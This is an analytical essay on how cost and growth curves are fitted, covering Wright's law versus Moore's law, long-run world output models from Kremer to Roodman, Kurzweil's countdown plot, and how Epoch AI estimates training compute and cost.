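Wright's original claim was narrower than what is now called Wright's law. It covered one aircraft model built in one plant, and the 20% applied only to labour. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) gives his exponent for raw materials as 0.0732, a fall of only 5% per doubling. If a plane's cost were half labour and half materials, the first doubling would cut it by 12.5%, and the rate would then move towards 5% as labour's share of the total shrank.

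Later researchers applied the curve to the total cost of whole industries, and governments used it to justify subsidies. If production lowers cost, paying for extra production now makes the product cheaper for later buyers. That argument holds only if w measures an effect of production on cost.

### The case for learning by doing

The most direct evidence for such an effect comes from psychologists, who have timed people as they rolled cigars or read inverted text and found that the time per task falls roughly as a power of the number of repetitions. In these experiments, repetition clearly causes the drop in time.

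Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, review similar evidence from factories. One study of a car plant traced how workers on one shift passed what they had learned to workers on another. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer add a case from the Ford archives, the M-20 armoured car. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. If large production runs had been the only source of savings, hours per car should have risen when output dropped.

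Cumulative production may also be a proxy for something other than practice. A later study of American Liberty ships, which had been a standard example of learning, found that most of the improvement came from additional machinery. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions the possibility that cumulative production indicates how much profit a technology offers, and so how hard firms work to improve it. Either explanation could still support subsidies if extra production leads firms to invest more in machinery or research, but not if costs would have fallen just as fast anyway.

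The generalised Moore's law describes that possibility. Gordon Moore's original law concerned computer chips, but the general version claims that the cost of any technology falls exponentially with calendar time:

y = B·e^(−mt)

Production does not appear in this equation. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that if cumulative production also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), eliminating time gives Wright's law with

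w = m/g

With m = 0.10 and g = 0.30, cost falls 9.5% a year, cumulative production rises 35% a year, and w is 1/3. The learning rate is then 21%, close to Wright's figure, even if nobody in the industry learned anything from production.

### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six formulas forecast the logarithm of unit cost. They used yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, in series of 10 to 39 years. The formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, one based on annual production alone, one based on both annual and cumulative production, and one based on both time and cumulative production.

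Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology, they took a year in the past, fitted each formula only to the data before it, and forecast the cost in later years. They repeated this for every possible starting year and measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. This produced 37,745 errors for the five formulas they kept in the final comparison.

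Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. For all five formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error began between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. The error plots use base-10 logarithms, so a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly 3 after twenty. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law.

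Wright's law produced only slightly more accurate forecasts than the next-best method, even though the comparison favoured it. Its forecasts used the cumulative production that the industry actually reached. A real forecaster would have to predict production first, and any error in that prediction would carry over into the cost forecast.

Nagy and colleagues dropped the formula that used both time and cumulative production because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecast errors. When cumulative production grows exponentially, its logarithm rises almost linearly with time, so a regression can give one variable a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. The two effects cancel in the years used for fitting, but they stop cancelling if growth later changes even slightly, and the forecast can then be far off.

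The formula with annual production did only slightly worse than the others, so Nagy and colleagues inferred that economies of scale are important. But annual production that grows exponentially is also nearly interchangeable with time, so this formula would forecast about as well even if scale had no effect. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that technologies whose annual production fell substantially would be a better test, and that their database has few of them.

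To check Sahal's formula, they estimated m, g and w separately for each technology and plotted w against m/g. The points lay close to the line on which the two are equal. This reveals less about costs than it seems to, because if the logarithm of cumulative production is an exact straight line in time, regressing log cost on it is the same as regressing log cost on time with the horizontal axis rescaled. The fitted w then equals m/g for any cost series, even one that rises for a decade and then falls sharply. The plot does show that cumulative production grew steadily enough for the two regressions to give nearly equivalent results.

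That steady growth is an empirical finding rather than an accounting identity, because nothing in the definition of production makes an industry grow by the same percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues present the tendency as a previously unnoticed regularity, but exponential fits to their production series ranged from very good to rather poor, and many of the series were too short to establish a trend. They also wrote that their database had too few cases of non-exponential production growth to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's.

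### Running totals and the spurious-regression warning

Cumulative production is usually much smoother than annual production, because each year adds only a small part of the total. Suppose a factory has made 100 machines and plans to make 10 more this year, but a strike halves its output. Annual production is 50% below plan, but cumulative production is less than 5% below, at 105 machines instead of 110.

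Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how strong this smoothing is. If log production grows by g a year on average, with random yearly variation of variance s², then the yearly growth of log cumulative production has a variance of about

s²·tanh(g/2)

For small g, tanh(g/2) is close to g/2, so at 10% growth the variance falls to about a twentieth and the standard deviation to less than a quarter. In their data on primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.256 for production and 0.040 for cumulative production. But smoothing alone doesn't produce an exponential trend. If annual production stayed constant, cumulative production would grow by a smaller percentage each year.

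The treatment of missing history also pushes the total towards an exponential. Records seldom go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues assumed that production had grown exponentially before the record began. They estimated the starting total by dividing production in the first recorded year by production's average growth rate. If an industry's record begins with 10 units and production grows 5% a year on average, the starting total is 200. The total then grows by 10/200, or 5%, in the first year, which matches the average growth of production.

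Lafond and colleagues studied 51 technologies, mostly from the database Nagy and colleagues had used. When they regressed log cost on log cumulative production, about half the cases showed the warning sign associated with Granger and Newbold, a Durbin–Watson statistic below R². Further tests generally did not support the idea that cost and cumulative production stay close to a fixed relation in the long run. They therefore regressed yearly changes in log cost on yearly changes in log cumulative production.

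They concede in a footnote that this does not solve the problem. Regressing changes on changes usually helps because an intercept absorbs the average change, so the slope depends on deviations from it, but their regression has no intercept. If cost falls 5% a year because materials get cheaper, while cumulative production rises 10% a year, the regression returns a w of about 0.5 even though production has no effect on cost. Adding an intercept would leave too little variation in the growth of cumulative production to estimate w precisely.

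The estimates of Lafond and colleagues show how closely the fitted exponent usually follows the ratio of the two rates.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost (m) | Yearly growth in log cumulative production (g) | m/g | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
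| Isopropyl alcohol | 0.039 | 0.023 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The exponent for isopropyl alcohol implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 69%, a learning rate few engineers would believe for a bulk chemical. But at a growth rate of 0.023 a year, a doubling takes 30 years, and a cost that falls about 4% a year falls by 69% in that time. Wind turbines fit the formula worst because their cumulative production grew unevenly: the standard deviation of its growth rate was nearly as large as the average.

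Since w is approximately m divided by g, a plot of w against g for all 51 technologies would slope downwards even if m and g were unrelated, like any ratio plotted against its own denominator. The slope would not by itself show that slow-growing industries learn more from each doubling.

Lafond and colleagues also derived how large the forecast errors should be if Wright's law is true. Suppose a forecaster estimates w from n yearly changes and predicts cost τ years ahead, with future production known. The variance of the error in log cost is

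σ²·[τ + (τ²/n)·r_f²/(r_p² + s_p²)]

where σ² is the variance of the yearly noise in cost, r_p and s_p are the mean and standard deviation of past growth in log cumulative production, and r_f is its mean future growth. Moore's law gives the same expression without the final fraction. When growth is perfectly steady the fraction is 1, and neither law can forecast better than the other. For solar modules it is 0.85 if growth continues at its past average, and it reduces only the second term. Hindcasts on such data would therefore hardly favour Wright's law even if it were exactly true. The near tie in their own hindcasts, with a slight edge for Wright's law, is what this algebra leads one to expect, although a 2008 study by Alberth had found the experience curve far superior to a time trend.

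Lafond and colleagues tested their method by simulating data sets in which Wright's law holds, and found that the real forecast errors were compatible with these simulations. They note that they did not test whether the errors would also be compatible with a spurious law. That test would require a null model, such as the one Peter Thompson published in 2012. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that he simulated products whose cost depended only on time and persistent random shocks, and whose buyers bought more when prices fell. Experience-curve regressions on these data still showed an effect of experience.

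### When production growth slows

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once the growth rate of cumulative production changes. If that rate drops from g = 0.30 to 0.10 in the earlier example, where m = 0.10 and w = 1/3, cumulative production grows by a factor of e^(0.10 × 10), or 2.72, over ten years. Under Wright's law, cost falls to 2.72^(−1/3), or 72% of today's level. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time and falls to e^(−0.10 × 10), or 37%.

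A drop from 0.30 to 0.10 is a severe slump because it requires annual production to fall immediately by two-thirds. If annual production only stopped growing, the cumulative total would quadruple in ten years, and cost under Wright's law would be 63% of today's, still far above 37%.

Even a gap this large would not be enough to choose between the two laws using one product. The logarithms of 0.72 and 0.37 differ by 0.67. Solar module prices vary around either law by about 0.15 a year in logarithms, and over ten years independent shocks of that size accumulate to a standard deviation of 0.15 × √10, or 0.47. The two forecasts would therefore be less than one and a half standard deviations apart, before allowing for error in the estimated exponent. A convincing test needs many products whose growth changed.

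Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast that solar electricity will cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 if past exponential trends persist. If deployment also kept growing at its present rate, Wright's law would give the same answer. But at that rate solar and wind would provide all useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under plausible deployment scenarios, Wright's law gives 12 to 15 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the difference small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast and call the choice of method an open question.

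Their data on wind are a problem for both laws. Turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year since 1980, but the remaining investment costs, such as installation and permits, have not declined in almost three decades of data, despite rapid growth in the number of turbines. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour. A single power law or exponential fitted to the total cost would miss this floor, because the falling turbine costs dominate the total in the early years and the constant costs dominate it later.

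*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) compared 28 fields of technology, using the number of patents as its main measure of effort. Performance improved roughly exponentially with time in all 28 fields, while fewer than half showed a good power law between performance and patents. In the fields where patents did not grow exponentially, Sahal's formula gave poor estimates, but performance still improved roughly exponentially.

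The published version, *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016), concludes that when designs change, Wright's law "appears to be a shadow of Moore's Law". It also finds that the power-law exponent depends on how effort is measured. This follows from w = m/g, because g, the growth rate of effort, differs between patents, revenue and production.

However, patents are a poor substitute for production. A factory can learn a great deal without filing any. Magee and colleagues analysed production and revenue data only for integrated circuits, so their results are stronger evidence against a power law in patents than against Wright's law itself. They also suggest that experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory, the situation Wright studied.

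### Nordhaus on biased learning rates

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus warned against building learning rates into models of energy and climate policy. He based his argument on the behaviour of buyers as well as the shared time trend.

Suppose that log cost falls by a each year for reasons unrelated to production, and that cost also falls as cumulative production to the power −b. The true learning exponent is b. Buyers respond to price, so that a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%, and sales would grow at a rate d even if the price stayed the same. If price equals cost and everything grows steadily, an analyst who regresses log cost on log cumulative production finds not b but

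w = (a + b·d)/(a·ε + d)

If a and d are both 0.05, b is 0.10 and ε is 1, the fitted exponent is 0.055/0.10, or 0.55. An analyst would report that each doubling of production cuts cost by 32%, when the true effect is 7%. Even if production had no effect on cost (b = 0), the fitted exponent would be 0.5.

Rearranging the formula shows that the fitted exponent exceeds the true one whenever a is positive and b·ε is below 1. The bias remains even if buyers do not respond to price. Setting ε to zero in the example raises w to 1.1, because production then grows less than half as fast while cost falls only slightly more slowly. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, Nordhaus attributed some published exponents above 1 to neglecting independent progress, and regarded values between 0 and 0.5 as realistic.

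Adding time to the regression, the obvious remedy, produces the formula that forecast so badly in the hindcasts of Nagy and colleagues. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that adding a time trend changed some exponents in Nordhaus's own data by more than a factor of ten. To separate a from b, an analyst needs production that changed for reasons other than cost and did not grow steadily.

### Evidence from wartime production

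American military production in the Second World War came close to meeting both conditions. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the army ordered what it needed to fight, with little regard for price. Production of many weapons then levelled off or fell. Cumulative production and time were still correlated (0.59 to 0.86, depending on the data), but less closely than in most studies of peacetime industries.

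Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three data sets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products. The third has price indices for army contracts, seven of which they used in their main regression. For each data set, they estimated how much cost falls with experience and how much it falls with time alone. The table's final column is the time trend divided by the average fall in cost.

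| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Exponent for experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 0.8% | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.106 | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the two contributions as roughly similar. Experience therefore lowered costs, but by less than the usual learning rate of 20%. The exponents in the table correspond to falls of 14%, 4% and 7% per doubling of experience. As in Wright's own figures, the effect is larger on labour than on total cost.

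The labour data support this conclusion best. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed each product its own time trend, the labour result barely changed. With the same change, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value. Even in the main regression on contract prices, neither experience nor time was statistically significant when both were included.

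The way the data were built could also have produced part of the relation. Output is used to calculate both cost per unit, which is total cost divided by output, and cumulative production. If a clerk recorded too many tanks in one month, tanks would look cheaper and experience would look greater. To correct for this, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used the previous period's output and experience as instruments, and their results did not change.

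Officials often used Wright's law when negotiating aircraft contracts, so some contract prices may follow the law because the negotiators assumed it. Later renegotiation against actual costs would have reduced this effect, which does not apply to hours of labour.

The time trend is also hard to interpret. In the labour data it is roughly 25% a year, much faster than ordinary technical progress, and it probably includes the rapid wartime installation of new machinery. The split between experience and time also depends on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had to estimate. Under other assumptions they considered plausible, the share due to time could rise to about 70%. Wartime factories also mass-produced fairly fixed designs. Magee and colleagues expect experience curves to work best under those conditions, so experience may matter less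 for products that change every year.

If half of the 0.10 yearly fall in log cost came from time and half from experience, the true learning exponent would be 0.05/0.30, or 1/6, instead of 1/3. In the earlier forecast, where growth in cumulative production drops to 0.10, log cost would then fall by 0.067 a year. After ten years, cost would be 51% of today's, between the 72% under Wright's law and the 37% under Moore's.

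## Growth curves fitted to reconstructed history, 1960 to 2020

Some AI forecasters have fitted curves to estimates of world population and output that go back to 5000 BC or earlier, when nobody measured either. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that growth in total world output has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years, although income per head in the richest countries has grown steadily for the past 150. If that acceleration follows a law, another one this century would be less far-fetched than recent decades make it look.

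### An equation that reaches infinity

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues argued that population growth depends on the number of people, partly because people copy each other's innovations. In the notation that Roodman (2020) uses in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, their equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is population or output, and s and B are constants. Dividing by y shows that the growth rate is s·y^B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as y rises, and the solution is

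y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

which becomes infinite at the date t_c. Suppose B is 1 and a population of one million grows at 1% a year. It doubles in 50 years and is then growing at 2%, so the next doubling takes 25 years, the one after that 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, when the population becomes infinite. Exponential growth at 1% would have produced 2.7 million people by then.

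Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and put t_c at Friday, 13 November 2026. Open Philanthropy describes the prediction as tongue in cheek. By 2020, population growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

The solution is a power law in the time remaining before t_c, so it is a straight line on logarithmic axes if the horizontal axis counts years before t_c. This axis gives recent centuries a lot of weight. On a plot that starts in 10,000 BC and counts years before 2050, the period from 1700 to 2019 takes up about 40% of the width.

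In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the equation an economic basis. In his model, more people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, and better technology feeds more people. Kremer regressed population growth on population in a series that began in one million BC. Roodman cites two estimates of B from this work, 1.03 and 1.22.

Roodman (2020) applied the idea to world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for general readers. In his technical paper, he added random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a late invention changes the path of output from then on. Using data starting in 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10^−69. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model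 of economic growth* expresses the forecast as a 50% probability that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. The predicted date is also not very stable. With data only up to 2000, the median predicted year for the explosion was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later.

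### Where the early figures come from

World output equals population times output per head, so a historical series needs estimates of both. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, warns that agreement between the estimates does not make them correct. For example, the figure of one million people in 300,000 BC comes from multiplying an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres.

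Evidence on output per head is even thinner. De Long began with estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for the years since 1820. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with an extra $1,165 of income per head (adjusted R² of 0.84). De Long assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used it to impute incomes from population growth back to one million BC.

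Readers can repeat De Long's calculation from his tables. Income per head is about $340 plus $1,165 for each percentage point of annual population growth. The $340 is his figure for one million BC, when population hardly grew. Roodman found that De Long averaged three successive growth rates for each date. For 1500, these are 0.194% a year from 1400 to 1500, 0.249% from 1500 to 1600, and zero from 1600 to 1650. Their average is 0.148%, which gives $512, the figure in De Long's table. The same formula reproduces his $404 for the year 1 and $494 for the year 1000.

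De Long's estimate of output in 1500 depends on the population in 1650. If an analyst uses this series to test whether larger economies go on to grow faster, later population growth is a component of both the size of the economy and its growth rate.

These incomes come from a version of the series that De Long calls "ex-Nordhaus". His preferred version also multiplies total growth since 1800 by four, because about three-quarters of modern spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist then. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Over two centuries, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing to growth before then, which makes the acceleration larger. A third version holds income per head constant before 1500, so output in that period is population times a fixed number.

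De Long was open about this. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, reprinted by Equitable Growth in 2014, he wrote that "we can make data up out of thin air" by inferring poverty from slow population growth. He also cited independent evidence from skeletons, which show malnutrition, and from the height of adult men, who were about 63 inches tall in the preindustrial past, compared with 69 today. This supports the claim that incomes were low, but it can't show whether growth was speeding up between 5000 BC and AD 1000.

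Maddison's own early figures also contain assumptions. According to De Long, Maddison preferred to assume that between 1500 and 1820 income per head did not grow in Asia and Africa, grew 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew 0.2% a year in Western Europe. Estimates of ancient incomes depend on very few observations. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* describes an estimate for the Roman Empire by Scheidel and Friesen, who had one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt over a century. Converting their result into dollars also requires assuming that a subsistence diet was worth $400 a year.

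Roodman rejected De Long's method because it takes a relation from a period of rising incomes and applies it to one when incomes hardly rose. He used Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, assumed income per head of $400 in 10,000 BC, and filled the gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income per head changed in proportion to the logarithm of population. He acknowledges that this can go wrong. Historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death killed much of the population, but in his series world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

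De Long's formula and Roodman's interpolation both carry over any acceleration in the population estimates, but neither creates it. If population had grown at a constant rate, both would give exponential output. Roodman's rule also changes the exponent, B, that relates the growth rate of output to its level. Suppose income per head rises from $450 to $570 while population grows from 265 to 425 million. The rule then makes income per head proportional to the square root of population, and output proportional to population to the power 1.5. If the population growth rate is proportional to population, the growth rate of output will be proportional to output to the power 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An estimate of B at 0.67 from this stretch of data would therefore partly reflect the interpolation rule.

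Hanson (2000) gives the best defence of such series. If most people lived near subsistence, consumption per head hardly changed, so population is a reasonable guide to total output before 1500. That justifies using the series as rough estimates of output, but it also means they add almost nothing to the population data. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, concludes from De Long's ex-Nordhaus series that economic and population growth rates both rise roughly in line with size, but these are not two separate findings for the centuries before 1800.

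Slate Star Codex's *1960* claimed that economic progress had formed a "near-perfect straight line" pointing to the early 21st century. It suggested that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted the date. But no ancient Egyptian could have known the relation De Long used to calculate ancient incomes, because it was observed after 1820.

### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

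Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked how much of the curve depends on the doubtful data. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He then fitted the growth equation to population from 10,000 BC onwards, adding later observations one at a time. The exponent was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750, so the earlier data alone did not rule out exponential growth.

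When he gave more weight to observations that cover longer periods, the exponent was significantly above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one observation, the growth from 10,000 to 5,000 BC. Without that observation, the exponent again became significant only around the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel also described a simple null model in which a population does not grow at all before 1700 and grows at a steady 2% afterwards. Fitting the regression to this history gives an exponent well above zero, although the growth rate changed only once. A positive exponent over the whole record therefore shows that growth became faster at some point, which nobody disputes, but not that it had been accelerating for thousands of years.

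Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, whereas any B above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also objected that the null model does not account for the errors around the fitted curve. If growth had changed in one step, a smooth curve would be too high for some long periods and too low for others, and a check of the errors, such as Kremer had made, should reveal this. The errors in Roodman's own model follow this kind of pattern. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was increasingly high relative to the model's predictions, and since 1960 it has fallen steadily further behind them. Roodman concluded that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

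The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration with a different calculation. If population grew fivefold from the year 0 to 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold. No plausible estimate allows that, so growth must have accelerated between the two periods. But he agreed that population in the year 0 is very uncertain. If it only doubled between then and 1500, the earlier growth would have been 100-fold, much closer to the roughly 40-fold growth in Kremer's figures. Christiano conceded that this removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but he thought it left the question open and did not favour a single jump.

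Roodman's checks for bad data do not settle the matter. He multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, then repeated the test dividing instead. The median explosion year moved only to 2043 and 2050. But both tests shift all the early figures in the same direction, whereas Christiano's calculation depends on an error at one date. Replacing Roodman's series with De Long's mattered more. With both ending in 2000, B fell from 0.595 to 0.517 and the median explosion year moved from 2031 to 2022. The model still predicted an explosion, which is to be expected because both series rely on similar population estimates.

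Despite these problems, the data still show a large rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution and much slower average growth over the preceding ten thousand years. But they don't support the claim that one equation governed the whole period, because the pre-industrial data are too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few jumps.

The forecast of rapid growth from AI depends less on reconstructed history than it might appear from the fitted curve. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that a history of separate growth modes would weaken his case only somewhat, because another mode could follow. Hanson, who modelled history that way, projected a new mode in which output doubles every two weeks or less, but he extrapolated from very few transitions. The mechanism behind Kremer's equation provides a stronger argument. The feedback from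 output to population broke down when richer families began having fewer children, which helps explain why growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could replace human researchers, more output could fund more of them and restore the feedback. That argument depends on what AI can do, and little on population estimates for 5000 BC.

### Kurzweil's countdown plot

The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented a different kind of evidence for acceleration in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His plot "Countdown to Singularity" shows major events in biological evolution and human technology. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil takes this as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating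 together.

Both axes come from the same dates. The gap between an event and the next one is part of the time between that event and the present, so it can never be longer. Suppose a list contains events from 10^9, 10^8, 10^7 years ago and so on. The first gap is 10^9 − 10^8, or 9 × 10^8 years, and the second is 9 × 10^7. Every gap is 0.9 times the date, which means that

log gap = log date + log 0.9

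The slope and R² are both exactly 1. The dates don't have to be this regular. Sixteen dates picked at random on a logarithmic scale between ten years ago and a billion years ago still give an expected slope of about 1 and an R² that is typically about 0.97.

The arithmetic does not guarantee this line for every list. Events spaced evenly at 900, 800, 700 million years ago and so on would give a flat plot, because every gap would be 100 million years. A slope of 1 requires about as many events between one and 100 years ago as between 10,000 and one million years ago, because both periods span a factor of 100. The empirical question is why lists of major events are spread this way, and the compiler has a great deal of influence over that.

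François Meyer proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration in 1947 using a much shorter list. Roodman reports that Meyer's evidence from human history consisted of four upswings, dated to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. When these dates are plotted in Kurzweil's way, with 1947 as the present, the three gaps between them form a nearly straight line with a slope of about 0.9, so four chosen dates are enough to produce the pattern.

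The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested an explanation for such choices in a 2007 paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He listed historical milestones that came at ever shorter intervals and seemed to converge around 2040, but he questioned his own list. People may devote about the same amount of memory to the last decade, the last century and the last millennium. Recent events would then always seem closer together than older ones, and people in any era could conclude that history was approaching a climax.

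Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by pointing to 15 lists other than his own, whose sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He plotted the events on them and found the same trend. This makes it unlikely that he picked events to fit the line. It does not answer Schmidhuber's objection, because the compilers all looked back from roughly the same date and remembered recent events better than distant ones. Defenders can also point out that some of the early gaps are real. Life existed for a very long time before animals appeared, and the absence of inventions such as writing from that interval is not due to poor memory. This supports acceleration between a few very large transitions, but it is little evidence about the spacing of events in the last few centuries.

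Older lists could help separate the two explanations. If histories written in 1800 show gaps shrinking towards 1800, memory and selection would account for much of the pattern. If the gaps instead shrink towards a date in the 21st century, Kurzweil's interpretation would have better support.

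## How compute and cost series are built, and which fits that forces, 2018 to 2026

Many entries in the data series behind AI forecasts are estimates, because AI companies seldom publish how much computation a training run took or what it cost. Whitfill and Wu took their compute figures from Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Before fitting a curve to such a database, a forecaster needs to know which entries developers reported and which were calculated with a formula.

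### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

The database measures training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. If a developer reports the figure, Epoch AI enters it. Otherwise, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, the preferred method is to count the operations. A language model has N parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from D tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each of them, so the total is

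C = 6·N·D

A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the size of the model or its training data is unknown, Epoch AI works from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, usually 30–50% in large training runs. For example, OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 V100-days. A V100 chip has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. An earlier guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. An analyst who assumes the same utilisation throughout can't learn from the results whether developers got better at using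 their chips.

When little is known about either a model or its hardware, Epoch AI may infer the model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score.

Epoch AI is 90% confident that its best-documented estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3. For the most speculative, such as the one for GPT-4, the margin is a factor of about 31. *Estimation* does not report how many entries use each method, but users can count or exclude those entries with the database's method field.

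Assumptions that depend on the year can also create part of a trend. To estimate how fast training hardware has improved, Epoch AI started from 63 frontier models published since 2018, kept those with known hardware, and imputed the most likely number format where it was unknown. Developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019 and later moved to 16-bit numbers, which a V100 processes about eight times as fast. If an analyst assigns the format by year, the estimated speed jumps at the changeover. Most of that jump probably happened, but the imputed entries are not evidence of when it happened.

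### Training costs calculated from chip-hours

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of training 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They started from chip-hours, the number of chips times the hours of training, and charged each run for the value its chips lost:

cost = value of one chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

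The value includes a share of the servers and networking, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The factor 0.32 comes from assuming that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve performance per dollar, and that this improvement is 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38%, a year. Suppose a chip was bought for $30,000 one year before training began. When training starts, the chip is worth about $21,700 and loses about $0.80 an hour, so a run of 10 million chip-hours costs $8 million, plus electricity.

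Compute is also chip-hours multiplied by the speed the chips achieve. Chip-hours are therefore a shared component of cost and compute, and

log cost = log compute − log(FLOP per dollar)

Compute varies far more among frontier models than FLOP per dollar does, so a regression of cost on compute will almost certainly fit well, but its slope can mislead, as in the earlier worked case. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the cost per operation falls 28% a year, training cost grows 3.3-fold a year and appears to scale as compute to the power 0.79, even if every run in a given year has the same cost per operation.

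Google does not sell its AI chips, called TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate TPU prices for the 19 models trained on them. They scaled the cost of other companies' chips by relative performance and then adjusted for date, using the same 0.14 trend. A TPU that improves on its predecessor exactly at the trend rate therefore gets the same price. Their estimates for four generations released between 2015 and 2021 all lie between $5,054 and $5,463, although performance rose more than fivefold. Before depreciation and electricity, the cost of these 19 models is thus chip-hours times a near-constant, and plotting cost against chip-hours would only reproduce that formula.

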